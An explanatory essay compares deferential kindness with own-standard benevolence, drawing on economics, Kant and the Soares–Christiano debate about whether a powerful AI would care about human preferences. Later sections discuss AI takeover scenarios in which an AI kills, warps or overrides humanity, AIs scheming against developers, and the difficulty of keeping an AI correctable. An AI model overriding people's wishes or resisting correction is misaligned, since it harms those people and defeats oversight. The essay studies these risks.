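# Is respecting other people's preferences a more complex disposition than benefiting them by one's own standard?

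## What is the difference between respecting preferences and doing good by one's own standard?

Altruism is the disposition to benefit others for their own sake. An altruist can aim at what another person wants or at what the altruist thinks is good for them. The two aims usually lead to the same act, since most people want food, health and company, and most benefactors think those things are good for them. Philosophers, economists and doctors have long argued over what a benefactor should do when the aims conflict. A newer debate is about which aim is more complex for a mind to have.

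In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, Kaj Sotala describes a friend who collects ball-jointed dolls. Sotala does not particularly care about the dolls, but is happy when the friend gets a new one and would enjoy telling her about a doll she might like, because the collection is important to her. Another friend, out of real concern for her, might think the money would do her more good if spent on language lessons, and offer to pay for them. Sotala's attitude is deferential kindness, which means helping others get what they want because they want it. The imagined friend shows own-standard benevolence, which means helping others toward what the benefactor judges good for them, whether or not they agree.

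The same difference appears in more serious matters than hobbies. In another of Sotala's examples, a person who holds monogamy sacred wants a non-monogamous friend to keep living in the way that makes the friend happy. Sotala admits that some preferences are upsetting enough to make people want to override them.

Some people think deferential kindness is the more complicated disposition because it requires three things of the benefactor. The benefactor needs a model of the other person's values, such as which dolls she likes and whether she would rather find them herself. They must then defer to those values, treating her liking for a doll as a reason to help her get it. They must also hold back their own judgment, such as the opinion that dolls are a waste of money.

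People can meet one of these requirements and fail another. In *Interventionist Preferences and the Welfare State*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and colleagues (2025) had members of the US public make decisions about aid for people on food benefits. The participants had a poor model of recipients' preferences, overestimating what they would pay for food by more than half. When participants learned something about what a recipient wanted, they shifted their choices for that recipient strongly toward it. Yet many still would not let recipients choose for themselves. The researchers attribute this chiefly to an aversion to granting recipients autonomy, even where a participant believed that free choice would leave the recipient better off. This is a failure of restraint, but it seems to reflect a wish for control more than a judgment about anyone's good.

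### The contrast in economists' notation

Economists have a notation that shows exactly where the two benefactors differ. Call the benefactor i and the friend j. Let x_i and x_j be what each of them ends up with, and let α be the weight that i gives to j's side of things. A deferential altruist maximises

u_i(x_i) + α · u_j(x_j)

where u_j is j's own valuation of what j gets. A paternalistic altruist, in the economists' sense of the word, maximises

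u_i(x_i) + α · v_i(x_j)

where v_i is i's valuation of what j gets. Niehaus (2017), in *A Theory of Good Intentions*, draws the same contrast with other letters, writing w for the beneficiary's own payoff and v for the value the benefactor sets on the beneficiary's outcome. Pure altruism is the special case v = w. Outside that case the two can stand in any relation at all, down to v = −w, which is misanthropy.

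Suppose the doll and the lessons cost the same, paying for either lowers the benefactor's satisfaction by 2 units, and α is 0.5. The friend values the doll at 10 and the lessons at 5. The benefactor thinks the doll is worth 2 to the friend and the lessons 8.

| Gift | Friend's valuation, u_j | Benefactor's valuation, v_i | Deferential total | Own-standard total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doll | 10 | 2 | 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 | 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 |
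| Lessons | 5 | 8 | 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The deferential benefactor buys the doll, while the own-standard benefactor buys the lessons and would rather keep the money than buy a doll. Both give her interests the same weight and bear the same cost, and they differ only in the function they use to measure her gain.

Suppose the friend loses interest in dolls, and her valuation of one drops from 10 to 1. The deferential total for the doll falls to −1.5, so the deferential benefactor switches to the lessons. This is why Sotala would want to hear of such a change. The own-standard benefactor still gives the lessons, as before. Since both now give the same present, an observer cannot tell from a single gift which disposition produced it, and has to see what happens when the friend's wants change.

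Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, base their account on that response. They represent a benefactor by a function that takes the other person's preferences as input and returns the preferences on which the benefactor acts. The function is constant for a paternalist, who acts on the same preferences whatever the other person wants, and is the identity function for a conformist, who acts on the other person's preferences. Many benefactors will fall somewhere between, for example by ranking the options once by their own standard and once by the other person's, then adding the ranks.

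This approach avoids a weakness in the sums above, which depend on the units for the friend's satisfaction. If we divide her original valuations by four, the deferential benefactor keeps the money, although the friend still prefers the doll to the lessons. The approach has its own weakness, because the constant function covers both egoism and paternalism. A parent who picks the family holiday to suit himself and a parent who picks it for the children's improvement both ignore what the children want.

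Deference also comes in degrees. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) models this with a number, φ, between 0 and 1. When a person decides for someone else, φ is the weight she gives her own preference relative to the other person's preference as she perceives it. Even at φ = 0, when she defers completely, she follows only what she believes the other person wants.

A fully deferential benefactor has to take over more than a list of likes. The economists Archibald and Donaldson, whom Andersson and Lindberg (2009), in *Benevolence and the value of road safety*, quote, required that "each individual respect the tastes of others, no matter what he thinks of them". Andersson and Lindberg turn this into a condition on trade-offs. Let π₂ be another person's chance of surviving and y₂ that person's wealth, and let V₁ and V₂ be the utilities of the altruist and the other person. For a pure altruist,

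(∂V₁/∂π₂) / (∂V₁/∂y₂) = (∂V₂/∂π₂) / (∂V₂/∂y₂)

The altruist would trade another person's money for that person's safety at the same rate as that person would. A "safety paternalist" cares about the other person's survival but not about their money. Andersson and Lindberg designed a pair of survey questions to identify safety paternalists. The first offered respondents the chance to rent a road-safety device for a relative or friend. The second replaced the device with a voucher of the same value, which the recipient could spend on the device or on anything else. A safety paternalist may pay for the device but will refuse to pay for the voucher.

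Someone can agree with a person about which outcomes are bad and still override that person's preferences. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, gives the example of a car passenger who agrees with society that serious injury is worth avoiding. Society may still be more averse to risk than the passenger is, and override the passenger by requiring a seatbelt.

The word "paternalistic" can mislead here. Mori follows a usage in economics that applies it to any preference about other people's outcomes that doesn't depend on what those people prefer. Ordinarily, paternalism means overriding or bypassing a person's choice for that person's own good. The friend who offers lessons and leaves the dolls alone is paternalistic only in the economists' sense, while a friend who secretly cancels her order for a doll, for her own good, is paternalistic in both senses.

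### Kant, Shaw and a recent version

Immanuel Kant drew this contrast in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he wrote of another person that "I can benefit him only in accordance with his concepts of happiness". Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, connect the remark with Kant's view that people have a duty to pursue their own perfection and other people's happiness, but not their own happiness or other people's perfection. For Kant, I cannot make another adult's perfection my project, because it consists in that person setting ends by his own idea of duty, which nobody can do for him.

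Kant exempted young children and the insane from the rule. He also ruled out helping with immoral ends, and thought one should avoid tempting people into things that would later trouble their conscience. Finally, he allowed a benefactor to refuse people many things that they think will make them happy but he does not, so long as they have no right to them. The benefactor may therefore refuse what someone wants, such as the doll, but may not force on her what he prefers, such as the lessons, and count that as doing her good.

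George Bernard Shaw made a related point in *Maxims for Revolutionists*. He advised readers not to follow the golden rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated, because "their tastes may not be the same." In the notation above, a benefactor who follows the rule literally uses u_i(x_j) instead of u_j(x_j). He considers how much he would enjoy the gift, so if he likes chocolate ice cream, he gives it to someone who likes vanilla. A defender can reply that people want others to pay attention to their tastes, so the rule, rightly understood, requires them to pay the same attention to everyone else's. This reply works, but only by turning the golden rule into a rule of deference to other people's preferences.

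Shaw's target also differs slightly from own-standard benevolence. The man with the chocolate ice cream may have made a mistake about the other person, and would hand over vanilla if someone corrected him. The friend who pays for lessons need not be mistaken, since she may know that the collector would rather have a doll.

Joe Carlsmith draws a recent version of this contrast in an essay on what he calls niceness, which includes responding directly to other people's preferences and helping them "on their own terms". He compares this with a utilitarian benefactor who wants to improve his neighbours' hobbies, and who thinks that Jim would get more pleasure from Mozart than from trashy television and that Maria's stamp collecting has become a bit obsessive. Carlsmith defends only the weaker view that other people's preferences should carry some weight in themselves. He rejects pure preference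 utilitarianism, on which a benefactor would be solely a conduit for what everyone else wants, partly because some people are sadists.

### Four meanings of "more complex"

The question of complexity arose in the debate over what an AI far more powerful than humanity would do with people. The AI safety researchers Nate Soares and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether such an AI would care even slightly about weaker beings' preferences, in a way that left those beings well off. If this kind of concern is complex, a mind that nobody built to have it will probably lack it or have a useless version of it, but if it is simple, such minds may have it fairly often.

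"Complicated" can mean several things here, and length is the easiest to make exact. The description length of a disposition is the number of bits in the shortest full statement of it in a given language. A reader who replied to Sotala's essay proposed a practical version of this test, which is to write the disposition as code or mathematics and judge it not very complex if a fairly short program captures everything relevant. The length depends heavily on the language chosen. "Give her what she wants" is five words of English, but English speakers already know what wanting is, and a full statement for a machine without that concept would have to define it. Kant's exceptions would also add to the length if they are part of the disposition and not just advice on applying it.

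An instruction can be short and still hard to follow. "Always play the best move" is a complete instruction for chess, but no human player can follow it, whereas a patient clerk can follow the pages of instructions on a tax form. Respecting preferences may likewise be easy to state but hard to do, since the benefactor has to find out what another person wants. But a benefactor whose standard is health or lasting happiness has to find out what will bring it about, and that is not obviously easier.

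The two dispositions can also be compared by how narrow a target each one is. A disposition is a narrow target if only a small share of its possible versions leads to good results for the beneficiary. This is different from complexity. A telephone number is short but a narrow target, because one wrong digit reaches a stranger, while a soup recipe takes longer to write down but most changes to it still give an edible soup. Versions of deferential kindness differ over which preferences count: the ones a person voices, the ones their choices reveal, or their extrapolated preferences, meaning what they would want if they were better informed and had reflected more. Versions of own-standard benevolence differ over the standard itself, and a bad standard can do a great deal of harm.

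Finally, a disposition may be fragile, meaning that a person tends to lose or change it under reflection, temptation or growing power. A resolution never to drink again is simple, but people often break it within a week. Healthy adults hardly ever lose the grammar of their native language, though a full description of it would fill a thick book. A benefactor's deference might be fragile if they defer readily to people who can object, but stop once those people no longer can.

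One person can therefore call deferential kindness simple because it takes few words to state, and another can call it complex because most versions of it go wrong, without the two disagreeing. Evidence on one point also may not apply to another. If toddlers turn out to give people what those people want, that would count against the idea that deference is hard to carry out, at least in easy cases. But it wouldn't show whether the same children keep deferring once they are strong enough to do as they like.

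## Why might caring about preferences in the right way be a narrow target?

Soares and Christiano disagreed mostly about how narrow the target is. Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* argues that humans happen to have inherited a broad concern for other minds, and that an intelligent machine need not share it. In the comments, Christiano accepted this but objected to a further idea he saw behind the essay, that an AI in control of the world would care so little about people that it would kill them all and use their atoms for something else.

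Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, but he thought near-certainty was unjustified. His evidence was humans, the one intelligent species we know. Humans care a little about what weak agents want, meaning beings with preferences but too little power to make anyone respect them. People kill cows for meat, but not for arbitrarily trivial reasons, and they care slightly about cows getting what the cows themselves want. Christiano measured this concern by the share of its resources that a mind would spend on helping weak agents get what they want. He thought humanity would spend far more than a millionth. He took Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, and he found that confidence striking because the only known example suggests otherwise.

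Such tiny shares matter because an AI might control a great deal of resources. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, roughly twenty times the power humanity uses today.

Someone who reasoned that AIs will probably like art because humans do would be choosing a trait just because humans happen to have it. A critic might suspect Christiano of making the same mistake with kindness. Christiano replied that any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI will be kind, so humans did not choose the question because of their own peculiarities. Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a run of accidents in human evolution, but Christiano saw no reason to think those accidents were unusually favourable. He also thought that a mind with many unrelated preferences has many chances to include a kind one. If each of a thousand independent preferences had a one in a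 thousand chance of being kind, the chance that at least one was kind would be about 63%.

### The many ways to satisfy a preference

Soares agreed that a trillionth could give people an enjoyable future if the AI spent it on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubted that the AI would find that way. Christiano had used "kindness" to mean placing some weight on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents. Soares called this "pseudokindness" because he thought the ordinary word carried too many assumptions.

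One pseudokind AI might set aside a trillionth of its resources to grant people's wishes. Soares thought perhaps only the most careful and conscientious people would still be alive and well after using theirs. Another might try to satisfy a baby's preferences, and Soares asked whether it would let the baby age. A baby wants milk, warmth and company but has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that went by its present wants might keep it a contented baby forever. Parents hardly notice this problem because they take the baby's interests to include those of the adult it will become.

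With adults, an AI could go by stated, revealed or extrapolated preferences. Soares thinks that only going by something like extrapolated preferences would go well, and that this is a small part of the range of options. He is confident that a very intelligent AI could work out which version people would want it to use, but he doubts that it would care about using that one.

Soares also denied that humans are pseudokind. He guessed that people who met a young alien civilisation would influence its development by teaching the aliens "the meaning of friendship", rather than fulfil their desires or leave them to mature. Similarly, he might pay five dollars for all the fish to get what they want, but not if the same money could help them grow into creatures that understand friendship. A benefactor may never satisfy a preference, however cheap, if there is always a slightly better use for the money.

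Soares is describing own-standard benevolence. He expects humanity to treat the aliens as the friend with the language lessons treats the doll collector. If he is right, the human example shows that concern for weak beings can arise, but not that such concern can be deferential. His only evidence, though, is a guess about an imaginary meeting. The food-aid experiment by Ambuehl and colleagues partly supports each view, since participants showed both deference to recipients' wishes and reluctance to let them choose.

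### Asking first

Christiano thought that Soares had misdescribed how people help, because ordinary people who find that some creatures hate their help try something else. He allowed that some utilitarians might, without reflection, impose a kind of help that most people would find as bad as murder. But most helpers would ask the beneficiaries whether they wanted such help, and would not impose it if they didn't. Respecting someone's preferences often involves ideas such as autonomy and self-determination, so a helper can avoid disaster without calculating anyone's extrapolated preferences.

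This reply is easier to accept because Christiano set a low standard. He asked whether an attempt at kindness would lead to an outcome the beneficiaries consider as bad as death, while Soares asked whether it would go well by their own standards. An AI that left humanity alone on Earth and took the rest of the universe would pass Christiano's test but might fail Soares's.

Soares answered that asking may not be enough. He pictured creatures whose preferences are not very consistent, who endorse every step of a process and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. For example, a helper might offer a lonely man a drug that makes solitude a little more pleasant. The man accepts, finds that he wants company slightly less, and accepts the next dose. After fifty doses, each of which he agreed to, he wants to see nobody. Soares's own example was teenagers with foolish philosophies,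 who might commit themselves to those philosophies permanently if they had the power.

A helper who described the fiftieth dose at the beginning would have caught the problem. But besides asking, the helper has to foresee the end and decide that the man's first answer counts for more than his last. Another participant suggested that a helper who is unsure of doing right by some aliens can take the simpler precaution of leaving them alone and giving them no new powers, though the aliens then go without the help.

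After the exchange, Soares found it somewhat more plausible that an AI with stray motives would keep people alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's argument might support a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 for this, but had not settled on a figure. Explaining where he thought they differed, he said he could see how a motive to grant people's wishes within a budget might be simple or natural, but he was much more sceptical that a motive to do right by them in an intuitively reasonable way would be. On this view, the kind of deference people would want is more complicated than the simple kind, which is dangerous.

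### "Free people getting what they want"

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that AIs will pick up preferences from whatever ideas they read about, but suppose for the sake of argument that one AI does. In their scenario, "free people getting what they want" becomes one of the AI's millions or billions of preferences, and the AI devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources to it. They then list ways the AI might interpret the phrase.

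| What the AI does | What becomes of people |
|---|---|
| Grants anyone's wish, within a small budget and without safeguards | They die out the first time someone wishes for it |
| Separates people so that they cannot kill each other, then grants limited wishes | All but the most cautious ruin their minds or lives |
| Builds a small world and fulfils every apparent preference, including spite and vengeance | They live amid pain and cruelty |
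| Governs by the values of the 2020s | They chafe under those values as they grow wiser over tens of thousands of years |
| Lets humanity develop, but steers the development by its own odd preferences | They become something twisted to the AI's will |
| Counts nearly all life forms equally as people | Nematodes, the most numerous animals, get a paradise |
| Digitises everyone's brain and leaves the copies alone in a simulation | Whoever first masters the simulation rules it for ever |

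Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect the real outcome to be stranger. They think such readings rarely occur to people because people usually deal with other humans, who share most of their values. They grant that an AI could in principle aim at whatever people are trying to do, without a list of every human desire. But they think current methods are far too crude to build such an AI.

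Christiano's habit of asking first would deal with several of these cases. People who had outgrown the values of the 2020s would say so, and nearly everyone would object to one person's wish for extinction. Asking would not help where the AI had steered humanity's development, because the AI would have shaped the answers too. It also would not help with the nematodes, since that mistake is about whom to ask.

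Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI's other preferences would distort this one. Many people want to preserve nature, but with enough power they might still get rid of the insect larvae that eat other animals alive, or at least give the victims an anaesthetic. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too. This weakens Christiano's argument from many preferences, because the 63% above holds only if each preference operates independently. Yudkowsky and Soares are in effect predicting that an AI that starts by deferring to people's preferences will end up benefiting them by its own standard. Their comparison only partly fits, because a caterpillar would presumably be glad of the anaesthetic, so someone who gives it may be serving the caterpillar's preferences rather than overriding them.

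### Goals and vetoes

It may seem odd that a slightly wrong version of a good motive should end in disaster and not just in mild disappointment. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give a mathematical model of how it could happen. Let f(x) be the value that humans set on a state of the world x, and g(x) the value that an AI sets on it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The designers approve the AI if

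Pr[ |g(x) − f(x)| > α ] < β

The test allows the two valuations to differ by more than α in less than a fraction β of the states that the designers sample. Cross and colleagues prove that, however small α and β are, some g passes this test and is still catastrophic, in that human value falls to its minimum as the AI gets better at reaching the states it values.

To construct such a g, they start with f, add a thin spike that reaches 1 at the state humans like least, and make a few other changes. The spike covers so few states that the AI still passes. An AI with little power to shape the world will probably never get near the spike, but one with enough power will bring about the state humans like least.

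The result depends on the AI pursuing g to the limit. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) questions whether an AI has to do this. He grants that if a very powerful AI pursued slightly wrong long-term goals extremely hard, the world would end up nearly worthless to humans. But he thinks designers can rely more on motives that lead an AI to reject certain actions, and that those motives can be somewhat wrong without causing a catastrophe.

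Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second AI may still refuse every lie that would help it seize power, because the cases where the concepts differ need not include those lies. Two honest people can likewise disagree about contrived examples and both be trustworthy in an unusual real situation. Carlsmith also compares recognising a cat in a photograph with creating the most cat-like image possible. A program with a somewhat inhuman idea of a cat can do well at recognition. Errors in that idea matter more when the program creates an image, because it searches for whatever scores highest and may find something that scores well only because of those errors.

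A benefactor faces the same choice that Carlsmith describes for AIs that follow instructions. She can treat another person's preferences as a goal and try to satisfy them as fully as possible, or as a veto and drop any plan the person objects to. Christiano's ordinary helper applies a veto when he abandons help that people hate. Even a veto based on a rather poor idea of what people object to would probably rule out killing them. But a veto alone doesn't lead her to help anyone, so deferential kindness also needs a goal. A veto also misses the case of the lonely man, who never objects to a dose.

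Carlsmith admits that an AI that badly wants some outcome may look for the nearest plan its prohibitions happen to miss, or decide that the outcome is worth breaking a prohibition. His current guess is that motives based on prohibitions tolerate more error, but he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain machines smarter than people.

### Counting the bad versions

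The supplement lists seven bad readings, and anyone could add more, but their number alone doesn't show that a good reading is unlikely. That also depends on how likely evolution, upbringing or training is to produce each version. Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic versions exist, but say that finding their probability would take a prior distribution over versions. They consider a prior that favours simple functions, but the probability of any particular function then depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is roughly a choice of programming language. Description length also depends on this choice.

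*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) disputes a related argument, that AIs will probably scheme against their developers because more of the possible goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. It applies the same reasoning to a neural network trained on 992 problems to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers (counting from 0 to 9,999) and 19,999 possible sums. Of the functions that assign a sum to every pair, about 10^430,096,561 get all the training problems right, and the share of these that also get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Someone who gave every function equal weight would expect the network to fail on new problems, but such networks do learn to add.

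Bad versions can also lie very close to good ones without training reaching them. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained image-sorting networks to do badly on new examples. These networks were almost perfect on their training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training passed close to them but reached a network that scored 98.5%.

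The comparison with kindness has limits because the addition network faced new problems of the same kind as the old ones, whereas a mind that treats people well while they can resist may one day face people who can't resist. It would also have been reasonable, before anyone had tried large networks, to worry that they would memorise their training problems and fail on others. When little else is known, the number of bad versions can justify such a worry, but not near-certainty.

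Christiano's estimate has the same problem. In Soares's paraphrase, Christiano starts with a chance of about 50% that kindness would arise again, because it arose once, and is willing to go down to 10% but not to 0.1%. If the 50% comes from dividing the possibilities into "kind" and "not kind" and weighting them equally, it is no better founded than Soares's count. Belrose and Pope point out that the same method gives any event a 50% chance. If "not kind" is split into the supplement's seven readings, the chance of kindness falls to one in eight. If "kind" is also split into leaving people alone on Earth, curing their diseases and giving them a galaxy, the chance rises to three in ten. Christiano does have an observed case to support his estimate, if humans really are kind in the relevant way.

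In a passage of their book that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more matter and energy. By the same reasoning, a huge mix should also make it more likely that at least one preference is kind. They can reply that insatiable preferences are common and the right sort of kindness is rare, but they would then be assuming the rarity they set out to show.

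### Bad standards of the good

Own-standard benevolence has many bad versions as well. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and gives people the same "best" day over and over. They don't expect this to happen, but use it to show how much damage one omission can do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models such omissions with an agent that has limited resources and knows only some of the goals of the person it acts for. The agent has a reason to move resources from whatever its instructions leave out to what they mention.

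A standard can also include everything that matters but give it the wrong weights. Suppose a person's good depends on friendship, a, and health, b. Its true value is 2a + b, but the benefactor's standard is a + 2b. If time and money allow any combination with a + b ≤ 1, the benefactor puts everything into health and achieves a true value of 1, when 2 was possible. If the limit is a² + b² ≤ 1, the benefactor gives the person some of both and achieves about 1.79, when 2.24 was possible. With the same mistaken standard, the benefactor loses half the possible value in the first case and a fifth in the second.

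Cross and colleagues prove a general version of this. A combination of goods is efficient if nobody can increase one good without reducing another. If the feasible combinations are bounded, some standard that values every good will lead the benefactor to the efficient combination that is worst for the person. In their example, a restaurant's AI cares about both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

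Many mistaken standards do little harm, however. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Its goals are not quite what humans would want, but Thorstad argues that showing an error would be catastrophic takes a separate argument from showing that there is one. The same is true of slightly mistaken versions of deference.

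Carlsmith notes that the usual arguments for fragility also apply between human beings, whose values differ slightly. They imply that a well-meaning human with enough power and a slightly wrong idea of the good might be dangerous too. This doesn't refute the arguments, because AIs may differ from people much more than people differ among themselves.

The theorems also don't establish which disposition is the narrower target, because their proofs work whether f stands for how well a person's life goes or for how fully it satisfies the person's preferences. Soares's examples show that deference can go wrong in many ways. To show that it goes wrong more often than own-standard benevolence, he would also need to survey the ways such benevolence can go wrong and weight the failures of both by likelihood.

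Mistakes in deference may be easier to correct, though. If someone complains, a benefactor who defers to that person's preferences has a reason to change course, but one who acts on their own standard may only conclude that the person does not know what is good for them.

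## Is it simpler to point at someone's preferences or to write down a standard of their good?

Respecting someone's preferences could be a shorter disposition to state than benefiting them by one's own standard, even if the preferences are very complicated, because it can point to them without describing them. Someone sending an assistant to buy a present for the doll collector could write "get the first thing on her wish list", which is like deferring to her preferences. Describing a doll by its maker, height and eye colour would be like applying one's own standard. The first note is shorter and still works if she changes the list, but it is useless to an assistant who cannot find the list.

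A full statement of deference has a part that picks out the beneficiary, and a general procedure for reading off what that being wants. Call their lengths P and R bits. A full statement of own-standard benevolence needs the same P bits to pick out the beneficiary, plus S bits for the standard. Deference is shorter when

P + R < P + S, that is, when R < S

The collector's taste in dolls adds nothing to R, because the procedure stays the same whatever she likes.

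### An example with invented numbers

The bit counts in this example are invented. Suppose picking out a person takes 1,000 bits, defining pleasure takes 500, and a procedure for reading off wants takes 5,000. A full account of a good human life could start from a list by the philosopher William Frankena, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Complexity of value*. The list has eighteen entries, from life and health to adventure and good reputation. If each entry takes 1,000 bits to define, and the trade-off between each of the 153 pairs of entries takes 20, the account comes to 21,060 bits.

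| Disposition | Picking out the person | The rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise her pleasure | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Give her what she wants | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Promote her good by the full account | 1,000 | 21,060 | 22,060 |

Deference takes a longer description than the crudest standard of a person's good and a shorter one than the fullest, so which disposition is simpler depends on the standard. Deference also has crude versions. For example, a machine that does whatever a person says aloud has to understand speech, but it doesn't need a theory of what it means to want something.

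Someone who benefits others by their own standard could keep that standard short by defining good as pleasure alone, but few people would want the result. *Complexity of value* imagines an AI that is trying to learn what "worthwhile happiness" means. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a simulated world. Its teacher explains that friendships ought to be real, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. The standard keeps getting longer because the AI could not have worked out each answer from the ones before.

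Yudkowsky also argues that no clever principle is likely to shorten the standard, because hardly any string of 1,000 bytes has a description even ten bytes shorter. That is true of strings picked at random, but evolution and culture produced human values, and a simple process can have complicated results. Yudkowsky acknowledges that an idealised computer with perhaps 100 internal states might pick out human values by re-running evolution, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it found one like humanity. The program would be very short, but running it would take an enormous amount of computing and would be monstrous to the discarded species.

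The choice of language can also change the order in the table. When descriptions are computer programs, mathematicians call their length Kolmogorov complexity. Switching from one universal language to another changes this length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them (*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, 2025). In the example, deference is 16,060 bits shorter than the full account. A switch could lengthen one and shorten the other, so a constant of 8,030 bits, about a kilobyte, might be enough to reverse the order. Translators between real programming languages are usually much longer than that. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly either, so a shorter program may exist than the one we've found.

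### Pointing as an upper limit

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, observes that all the information needed to specify human values must in some sense be inside human brains. He therefore distinguishes the length of the values themselves from the length of a program that would take a full description of the world, including its people, and output their values. A narrower program would only have to identify a task people want done, and he sees no strong reason to think it must be long. But he says nobody has proposed satisfactory pseudocode for any version of the problem.

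Yudkowsky and Soares's point that an AI could aim at whatever people are trying to do, without a list of their desires, comes from a footnote to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write there that the difficulty of loading all of humanity's varied preferences into an AI is "bounded by" the difficulty of giving it such a goal. In terms of length, let V be a full statement of what people want and W a description of the world with the people in it. Then

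K(V | W) ≤ P + R + c

where K(V | W) is the length of the shortest program that outputs V when given W, and c is a small constant. However detailed V is, specifying it this way costs no more than pointing does.

This is a substantial concession because it removes a common reason for pessimism, namely that people want many things in particular proportions and will want different things as they grow wiser. Yudkowsky and Soares say it removes only that reason. They expect the right notions of "humanity" and of what people are "trying to do" to depend on many value-laden concepts. They also think it matters much more that an AI be willing to let people correct the mistakes they made in building it, and they expect that willingness to be hard to preserve as the AI becomes more capable.

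A designer can use the same shortcut for own-standard benevolence, as long as the standard is in somebody's head. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a person defines the value of a world in one line, as how good they would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. A designer who wanted an AI to help the doll collector by her friend's standard could likewise point at the friend. The statement would need 1,000 bits for the collector, 1,000 for the friend and 5,000 for the procedure that reads off what the friend thinks, for a total of 7,000 bits, compared with 6,000 for deference. It would also need a clause to separate the friend's views about the collector's good from everything else the friend wants, such as help with moving house.

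### What the benefactor already has

The friend doesn't have to describe her own standard, because she already has it. This suggests measuring a disposition by how much someone would have to add to a particular mind to produce it. Suppose referring to something already in a mind takes 30 bits, enough to pick out one item among a billion. The invented numbers then change as follows.

| Disposition | Starting from nothing | Given the full account | Given the full account and a model of people |
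|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise her pleasure | 1,500 | 1,500 | 60 |
| Give her what she wants | 6,000 | 6,000 | 60 |
| Promote her good by the full account | 22,060 | 1,030 | 60 |

The middle column describes a benefactor who has firm views about the good life but has never considered what anyone else wants. For this benefactor, deference takes the longest description of the three dispositions. In the last column, the benefactor also has a model of people that includes their pleasures and wants. Each disposition then needs only one reference to the person and one to the thing to promote, so all three descriptions are equally long.

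Measurements of this kind exist for other tasks. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest programs that would make a language model reach a given score. Before adaptation, the models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, just over half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%.

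They also tested how well models follow instructions. When Olmo3 7B had been trained on a great deal of text but not yet as an assistant, it needed a program of about 25 million bits to reach its best score. After assistant training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped. That training included data for this test, which may explain part of the drop. Following instructions is at most a crude form of deference, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not measure anything like a standard of welfare. But their results show that a model that already has the relevant knowledge can need very little additional information to perform a task.

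### Sotala's hypothesis

Sotala's *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* in effect puts people in the last column. It proposes that people simulate one another almost constantly, because they could not coordinate otherwise. Two people moving a table usually know without speaking who should take which end, because each can predict what the other would agree to. Kindness then requires one more component, which makes a person value the outcomes the simulated people would prefer. An AI has to predict what people want in order to follow their instructions well, so it might already have most of what it needs to be kind.

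A good model of people shortens the procedure for working out what they want, but the motive to satisfy those wants is an extra component that the model does not supply. In another of Sotala's examples, a servant and a despot who hate each other still have to predict each other's wishes, the servant to avoid punishment and the despot to know what the servant will do. Several readers made a similar point about psychopaths and narcissists, who may understand other people's feelings very well without caring about them. But an agent that benefits people by its own standard needs a motive too, so this is not a special difficulty for deference.

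Sotala concedes that human brains have complicated rules for when to feel this kindness and when to feel envy, fear or hatred instead, and that these rules depend on the details of human evolution. A full statement of human kindness would have to include them. But Sotala claims that the motive itself is simple and that an AI could have it without the rules.

The reader who proposed writing kindness as code expected the code to be long. If 1% of the human genome describes how to wire the brain, that is already about 10 megabytes. An adult brain might contain hundreds of terabytes, and if 0.01% of that concerned kindness, that would be about 10 gigabytes. But the second guess measures how much a kind person's brain stores, including what the person has learned about people. A skilled manipulator's brain may store nearly as much, so the guess does not measure how much would have to be added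 to make the manipulator kind.

Another participant answered the challenge with a short sketch in which a language model tells a story and regularly asks every character whether to undo the latest passage. If even one says yes, the model undoes it. The rule can be stated in one sentence because the language model already predicts what the characters would say. But it only gives them a veto, so one spiteful character could stop the story for everyone else.

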